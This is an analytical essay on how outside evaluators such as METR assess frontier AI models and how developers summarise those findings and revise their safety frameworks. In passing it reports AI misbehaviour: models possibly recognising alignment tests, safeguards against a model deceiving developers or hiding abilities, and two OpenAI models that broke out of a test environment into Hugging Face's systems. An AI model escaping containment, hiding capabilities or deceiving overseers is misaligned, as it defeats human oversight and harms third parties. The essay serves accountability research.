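Anthropic says METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were "consistent with" its own assessment of automated AI research. Readers can easily check this claim because Anthropic prints the findings 38 pages after the summary.

METR worked mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all of which Anthropic supplied. It also had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible, and ran three tests. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a constrained version of a popular contest to train a small language model quickly. In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. The third test measures reasoning about conceptual arguments. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on the speedrun than Fable 5 and Opus 5, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimised its training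 for similar tasks. It performed below expert level on the other two tests, which need more judgement.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's findings | Does METR support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from automated AI research is low. | METR gives no risk rating. | no |
| The model is well below Anthropic's researchers and engineers. | It is below expert level in research judgement, but especially strong where feedback is clear and plentiful. | partly |
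| Its ability to speed up research is in line with current trends. | The speedrun result is consistent with an "above-trend increase in specific capabilities". METR did not estimate the overall speed-up. | no, and there is some tension |
| It does not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. | METR suspects that the model's capabilities are not enough for full automation or drastic acceleration. | yes, tentatively |

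Anthropic's sentence is true, since nothing METR found contradicts a rating of "low". The tension over the trend isn't a contradiction either, because a model can jump ahead on one kind of task without speeding up research as a whole. But findings can be consistent with a claim and give it little or no support. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the model is well below Anthropic's researchers. Suppose also that findings like METR's would turn up 90% of the time if this were true and 60% of the time if it weren't. The findings should then raise the reader's confidence to about 86% (odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1). Findings that were equally likely either way would also be consistent with the claim, but they shouldn't change the reader's confidence.

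Anthropic has described METR's findings in nearly the same words for models on which those findings differed. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as on the expected trendline and wrote that METR's testing "was consistent with this conclusion". METR (2026) had run that model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found a roughly on-trend advance. Anthropic's sentence was a fair summary of that finding, but it left out METR's warning that these tasks couldn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do. By September, METR had an above-trend result to report, and Anthropic still used nearly the same sentence.

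Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card. In the summary, it no longer named METR and wrote only that "external testing" had produced findings consistent with Anthropic's determination. METR (2026) published its own text on Opus 5.5 the same day, repeating its caveat about thresholds and explaining that it had not assessed whether the model had particular alignment properties.

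In this way a narrow finding can make a broad claim seem more credible even though every sentence is accurate. Anthropic's card includes METR's full text, which is good practice and makes this comparison possible. The need to keep a summary short is a weaker defense, because "METR thinks the model probably can't automate multi-week research projects, though one result was above trend" is only two words longer than the sentence Anthropic used.

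### Reviewing the developer's reasoning

An outsider can also leave most of the testing to the developer and assess whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR did this in its May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, largely because of other evidence. This included METR's own evaluations and the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

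METR therefore vouches for Anthropic's conclusion but rejects the argument for it. METR rated five of the main claims separately and agreed with four. It was uncertain about the fifth, that ruling out full automation is enough to consider the risk low. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.

Much of the review concerns Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen that answer while putting the chance at 40%, which is far from "very low".

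Five of the sixteen at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic, and expected the company to correct its report. A reader of the public report could not have found the error, nor could an evaluator who only had access to the model. (METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of those conversations.)

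METR's agreement covers automated research in any field, but METR notes that it lacks expertise in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, and it did not review the sections of the Risk Report about them. For those fields it relied heavily on the absence of public reports, which is reasonable evidence about a model that has been in use for months but would be much weaker for a new one.

METR (2026) reached a similar result in an earlier review. In March, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model might have recognised them as tests.

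METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more important point in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A developer could truthfully summarise this review as "METR agrees that the risk is low" and leave out the more surprising judgement about the threshold.

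METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases are accurate, but "less than two" sounds as if two is a threshold the company hasn't reached.

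### Mentioned without a finding

The weakest grade requires only that an outside evaluator took part. In the introduction to the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it engages external evaluators to test different versions of a model, and that their input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decisions. It names no evaluator there and gives no results. Its statement would be true even if an evaluator had strongly advised against the release.

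No outsider attests to anything in that passage. Anthropic only declares that the testing took place and affected decisions. It adds that later sections describe the testers' specific contributions, as they do for METR, so the passage serves partly to direct readers there. It becomes a problem when someone quotes it on its own as evidence that outsiders approved the model. Naming the testers would not help much, since readers may credit a well-known laboratory with a judgement it never made.

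### What evaluation reports leave out

To judge how much an attestation is worth, a reader needs to know who did the work and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report this, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. An audit card covers six features of an evaluation. It should also justify the evaluators' choices and state their assumptions and the work's limitations. The information can go into an existing system card, so no separate document is needed.

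The researchers then examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. They gave each report 0 for a feature it left out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The table gives the average scores and illustrates the features with METR's work on Mythos 5.1.

| Feature | What it covers | Average, 0 to 2 | METR on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
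| Auditor identity | expertise and background | 0.75 | METR, as an organisation |
| Scope | what is evaluated and why, and when the result expires | 1.25 | capabilities relevant to AI research, not compliance with thresholds |
| Methodology | how the tests work and how to read the scores | 1.15 | three tests, plus benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview |
| Resource access | type of access, time, computing power, funding | 0.35 | ten business days, with the model's reasoning visible |
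| Process integrity | how the auditors were chosen and paid | 0.15 | unpaid |
| Review mechanisms | independent review, contacts, ways to correct errors | 1.10 | METR drafted, Anthropic could edit, METR approved the final text |

The reports scored lowest on access and integrity, the features that bear most directly on independence. Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access, and the other seven gave only the minimum. Seventeen did not describe how the auditors were selected or paid. All seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute) scored zero on integrity. Only three reports described the auditors' background, although 12 gave some details of their expertise.

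These scores cover 20 hand-picked reports, and METR at least has improved since. METR (2026) begins its own posting of the Mythos 5.1 findings with a note on independence, which explains that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Anthropic's card omits this note and introduces the findings as ones that METR "shared", so a reader of the card alone would not know that Anthropic could edit them.

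According to the text that Anthropic prints, METR used an additional source of information that it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. The text also doesn't specify which snapshot of the model METR tested. The results in Anthropic's card are for the final snapshots by default, but a reader has to assume that this applies to METR's tests too.

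An audit card discloses an evaluator's relationship to the developer but does not make the evaluator independent. Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly a report described the process, so a report could get full marks for integrity even if it stated plainly that the developer picked the auditor, paid for the work and rewrote the conclusions.

### Access, money and the right to publish

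Evaluators depend on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to cooperate next time. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list, METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three were about DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

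Outside evaluators can test a closed model after release without the developer's help, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to a less capable model. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score for "Fable 5" would have measured the less capable model.

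Developers also have a say in what evaluators publish, and the terms vary. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review of the February Risk Report or veto its publication, but did neither. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. It still warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

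METR's critical review of the February report came out even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, which is some evidence that depending on a developer for access doesn't always stop evaluators from criticizing it. The evidence isn't strong, because readers never see the reviews that a developer blocks. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact reviews but not block them.

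METR had such an agreement for its largest study so far of a single company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

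Readers therefore know what METR concluded but only part of the reason. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That assistance alone would give a speed-up of about 1.7 times if the contributions multiply (2^0.8), or 1.8 times if they add (1 + 0.8). Both figures are close enough to Anthropic's threshold of two that the redacted evidence could well determine whether an individual reader thinks the threshold has been reached.

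The redactions are a loss, but without an agreement of this kind the material probably wouldn't have been published in full either. METR would have seen much less, and the public would have had only Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". Heavy redaction is also avoidable. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the text.

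### Findings that go out of date

An outside evaluator's findings can be weeks old when they are published, as METR's were for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) published its summary on 9 November, but its observations were from 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR had tested an early snapshot and described the model as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. By the time the summary appeared, METR had finished the 11-week study of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

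METR dated its observations and pointed to the newer work, so a careful reader would not be misled. Someone who reads only a developer's statement that outside testing was "consistent" with its assessment can't tell when the testing took place or which version of the model it covered. The model may have changed since then, or the evaluator may have revised its view.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes to a model, its software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to attach explicit conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review a company again after a new release or serious incident, and continuously and automatically monitor the parts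 that change fastest. Staufer and colleagues also ask auditors to state when their results become obsolete.

This is a good answer in principle if the conditions are sensible. If every small update cancelled a finding, no finding would last long enough to be useful, but if only a new model name did, a developer could change a great deal without triggering a new review. Evaluators also can't apply the conditions unless the developer tells them what has changed, so they again depend on access.

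### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues also propose a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. They define an audit as a rigorous check of a company's safety and security claims by an independent party with deep access to non-public information. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, and the auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
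|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mainly the properties of a particular system | much of the information the company supplies | yes, "the peak of current practices" |
| 2 | risks across the company, with more non-public information | some company statements, though fewer | a near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | the company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | that the company is not engaged in serious deception | no |
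| 4 | the same, with checks strong enough to rule out serious deception | nothing that could hide serious deception | no |

Level 1 fairly describes most of the cases above, though it may seem low for the best work in the field. METR judged Sol partly from scores that OpenAI supplied, and Mythos 5.1 mainly from Anthropic's benchmark results and answers. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers that allow more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes.

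METR's 11-week study, finished nine months after that paper, comes closer to level 2 because it looked at a whole company and included interviews, staffing data and a private risk report. But it covered only one kind of risk, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. A level 2 audit would cover much more, including information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

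The two highest levels are hard to reach because an auditor would have to verify things it currently learns from the company: that the model it tested is the one the company uses, that the logs are complete, and that there are no training runs it hasn't heard about. An honest company could hand over this information, but the auditor would still need a way to tell that the company was honest. That probably requires inspecting model internals and computing records directly, without making them easier to steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site, or having AI systems analyse it and report only the results. They want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund research into these methods, and the leading developers to run early trials.

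The 2026 paper also proposes safeguards for auditors' independence at every level. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between an AI company and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Some of the paper's authors are from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do this kind of work, so they have an interest in more auditing. That isn't a reason to reject the proposal, but it helps explain why the paper also calls for an independent body to audit the auditors.

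## Promises in safety frameworks and their revision

A safety framework consists mostly of promises about models the developer hasn't built yet, so little of it can be tested yet. A reader who wants to rely on a promise needs evidence that the developer kept it when it applied, and that it is still in force, because developers can revise their frameworks. xAI, for example, revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026.

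### "Will", "may" and the present tense

The wording of a promise determines what would count as breaking it. These three sentences come from published policies:

- Google DeepMind, February 2025: "the safety case will be updated", both through red-teaming and as the company revises its threat models
- Google DeepMind, September 2025: safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring"
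- Anthropic, July 2026: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness"

Stelling and colleagues compare two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and quote what each says about revising safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind would break its commitment under the "will" version if it never revised a safety case, but it can't break the "may" version because it decides for itself what is necessary. xAI made a similar change in 2025. In February it committed to notifying law enforcement immediately, but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them.

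Most readers would take the Anthropic sentence as a report that the controls have been tested and reviewed, not as a promise. But Anthropic names no reviewer and gives no date or result. "Regularly" could mean every month or every other year, and "to ensure effectiveness" gives the purpose of the reviews, not their outcome. As a statement about the present, the sentence is a declared claim.

The sentence is also a promise to continue the practice. Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, who quotes it in *Silent Revision*, treats the present tense in a policy as being as binding on a developer as "will". That is a sensible way to hold developers to their policies, but a reader still can't tell whether the practice already exists.

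Firmer wording can also make a loss of detail harder to notice. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it "expected" security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by well-known experts. The newer sentence, from a separate compliance document, uses the firmer "are reviewed" but is vaguer about what the reviewers check.

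### Scoring the text

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much the frameworks commit each company to do. They scored twelve developers from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a developer would get if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve on every criterion.

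| Area | Median | Best developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where developers could borrow practices from banks, airlines and each other. The ceiling for risk analysis is low, probably because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of it for AI. For example, no developer stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

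Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules and don't report to the managers they are checking. Without them, the evidence that a developer kept a promise tends to come from the people who made the promise. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because of a statement that its framework falls under the company's general governance procedures, including internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

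A score of 0% for OpenAI or Amazon means that its framework contains no sentence about auditors that an outsider could hold the company to. The company may still have auditors. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it writes down, or less. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The scoring also can't distinguish a well-chosen threshold from one that is far too high, because it checks only whether the developer has described one.

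Because the method gives higher scores for firm wording, a company that hedges honestly will score lower than one that promises carelessly. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses. Ratings that include conduct can be very different. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% under this method, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

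Scores of this kind also go out of date. Six of the twelve developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, have since replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues scored.

### Changes that developers don't announce

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive safety framework versions from seven developers, covering 710 instances of a commitment. For each commitment in an older version, Zhu looked for the matching passage in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. New commitments got their own category. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how firmly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

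Zhu then turned to the developer's own account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post. Would someone who read only that account learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction? There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's change log states that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the reviews became less frequent.
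- **Silent.** OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". It reduced this to a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentions the change.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

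lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

The gap of 34 percentage points between the lenient and strict rates comes entirely from partly announced changes like Microsoft's. The lenient rate suits readers who will compare the two documents, since the change log at least shows them where to look. Readers who rely on the change log alone are better served by the strict rate, because they couldn't tell from the log whether Microsoft now reviews its framework more or less often.

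| Revision | Material changes | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |

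The other four revisions are all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rate, which is defensible but favors xAI. Counting xAI's roughly 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall figures to about 71% and 43%.

The rate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the text, because one vague line in a change log can leave many commitments unexplained. Zhu also counted whole sections instead of single commitments, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

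### Which way the promises move

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Those 230 include 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others, which Zhu counted as weakenings by rule. If the 54 are excluded from both totals, the share is 70%.

Three quarters of the 306 changes to existing promises weaken them, but that count excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up about 48% of the total. Whether a framework is weaker overall depends on how important each promise is, which Zhu doesn't assess.

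Weakenings were also harder to spot. On the strict count, developers failed to announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient count, they made 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings silently, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lenient count therefore gives little support to the idea that developers keep quiet about bad news. They mentioned both kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the weakenings.

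Even the strict difference is less certain than Zhu's p-value of 0.022 implies, because the calculation assumes that the changes are independent, and changes in the same revision share an author and a change log. The pattern holds in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those revisions include only two or four strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. People who write change logs may be more eager to describe new work they are proud of.

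### Anthropic's redlines

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, and no other developer in the study has published any. Zhu gives these five revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, then checks one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes in that revision, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unannounced on the strict count.

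A redline shows changes without explaining them. In this one, nine edits produced the five material changes, and another six were editorial, such as a new date. For two of the five, Anthropic did not publicly indicate whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker, so readers have to work that out themselves, though they have everything they need to do so.

Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 in February 2026. In an account of more than 14,000 words, the company explained why it was giving up some of its firmest commitments, including a promise to delete a model's weights (the files that make up the model) as a last resort for security. But the account leaves out 27 of the 86 material changes, even as part of a general category. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another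 moved the security audits to the compliance document, which now contains the vaguer sentence about regular testing.

Length therefore doesn't guarantee completeness. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate was lower where the developer had listed more separate items, and it was much less closely related to the number of words. Eight revisions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

A revision is even harder to notice when the developer replaces the file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such cases. Most were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another version 1.1 that had a narrower scope. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the replacement dropped the words "match or".

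### How far to trust the count

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of 45 from the rest. Codes from three fresh runs of the model differed from at least one of Zhu's codes on 249 rows, so Zhu reviewed those rows again, had new instances of the model recode them blind, and settled the remaining differences.

This second look lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes first counted as silent were reclassified as partly announced. The strict rate is therefore much more robust. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them also changed little, from 77% to 75%.

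Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but only moderately on whether the developer had announced them, with a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6, which is too low even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was "announced" or "partly announced".

Zhu wrote the rules, expected to find silent changes, and made the final decisions, and no second person coded anything. The models also came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The corrections mostly went against the hypothesis, which is somewhat reassuring. Zhu published every code and the passages behind it, so readers can check the decisions.

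### Were the promises kept?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) mainly provides evidence that developers have rewritten their promises, which doesn't necessarily mean they broke them. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators, and asked them for grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies have no framework, and none got higher than a D-.

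The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The grades warrant caution. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes their official reports are true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members are well known for their concerns about advanced AI. It also reports an objection from Mistral, which came last, that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

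The finding about pauses doesn't depend much on the panel's opinions, though, because readers can see most of it in the documents. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. In the 2026 version of its framework that Zhu quotes, it promises a delay if it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. OpenAI's case is less clear-cut because it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without them, but kept a promise to halt development at its highest risk level.

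Evidence that a company broke a promise is harder to find. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of suspected violations, and Gallagher describes the group's findings on four developers in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

The clearest case is xAI's limit on dishonesty. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk and, as with many of its other changes, published no explanation. Readers can't check the new statement against a published score, as they could with the old limit.

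Google's case is less clear. Its framework commits it to running new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it upgraded Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones confirming that the model was safe to launch. That may be true, but the public has no evidence for it other than Google's statement.

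### The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in the same month. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The card's introduction describes protections against people who might misuse the model. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework also required protections against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers or hid its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

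OpenAI responded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that the extra protections apply only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

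The sentence about safeguards is therefore true on OpenAI's reading of its framework and false on the Midas Project's, and more testing can't settle which reading is right. OpenAI is entitled to explain what it meant, but it could have clarified the framework beforehand instead of explaining it in the system card for the model in question.

OpenAI's argument about autonomy has a separate weakness. The company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. But it left the autonomy protections off because long-range autonomy hadn't been demonstrated, even though it admits that it has no definitive way to measure it. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy too, it might well have had to add those protections.

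The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) asked whether the models had reached that level. OpenAI didn't answer directly. It called the incident unprecedented and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

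Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models were at Critical on a plain reading of the framework. He conceded that the definition is open to dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. He also noted that these models had worked independently for days, which seems to meet the autonomy condition. This makes the question of the missing protections harder to avoid for later models, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was earlier and weaker.

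When OpenAI placed its model Astra at Critical in September, it reported pausing work that didn't meet its new security rules, which is a narrower step than halting development.

Outsiders could raise these cases only because a release, a published score or an incident gave them something to compare with the promise. They have no such evidence for most promises about security or internal use. The cases show that disputes and probable breaches occur, but nobody appears to have measured what share of their promises developers keep.

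### Too confident or too rigid?

Some critics object less to broken promises than to how confidently developers make them. In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents its contributors' own views. To show the problem, they added the missing qualifiers in braces. Anthropic's statement that its baseline protections suit every current model becomes "{we believe} the ASL-2 Standard is appropriate". Google DeepMind's plan for models that pose severe risks becomes a plan for models that "{we assess to} pose" them.

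A developer's promise to protect every dangerous model takes effect in practice only when the developer assesses a model as dangerous, although the wording suggests that the danger itself is enough. If the developer's tests miss an ability, the protections aren't triggered and the developer has still kept its word.

Collman and colleagues argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A list of foreseeable risks also leaves out the unforeseen ones, and the developers gave no estimate of how large those might be. Collman and colleagues conclude that the frameworks rest on an unstated assumption that the risks they don't cover are small. They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the risk they are willing to accept, along with their reasoning. They say NASA often does this for the chance of catastrophic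 failure.

Developers have since replaced all five frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found no numbers in the later versions they scored, which still supported the complaint that numbers were missing. Collman and colleagues reply to the objection that a made-up probability would only add false precision. They say a number at least gives critics something definite to challenge, which is fair if the developer also shows how uncertain the number is. Collman and colleagues also argue that an honest estimate would show the risk to be unacceptable, but their review of the documents can't establish that.

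The case for flexible wording starts from the same uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, argues that its firm commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a dangerous capability could have meant a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says it made no sense to bind one company while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher, who reports both arguments, also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

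Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a promise that distorts a developer's judgement of its own models can do more harm than no promise. If staff know that a finding of "dangerous" will stop the company, they have a reason to find otherwise. But flexible wording can also do harm, because if each developer may relax its safeguards when a competitor has, each company that does so gives the next a reason to follow. Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about several frameworks, and also note the industry's counterargument that fixed thresholds could penalise the more careful companies.

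Collman and colleagues agree with Karnofsky and Kaplan that developers can't predict what their models will be able to do. Collman and colleagues think developers should therefore keep wider safety margins and be ready to stop, while Karnofsky and Kaplan think they should make promises they can keep while others race. The choice depends largely on whether a pause by one company would reduce the overall risk or just let a less careful developer take the lead, which can't be determined from the wording of a framework.

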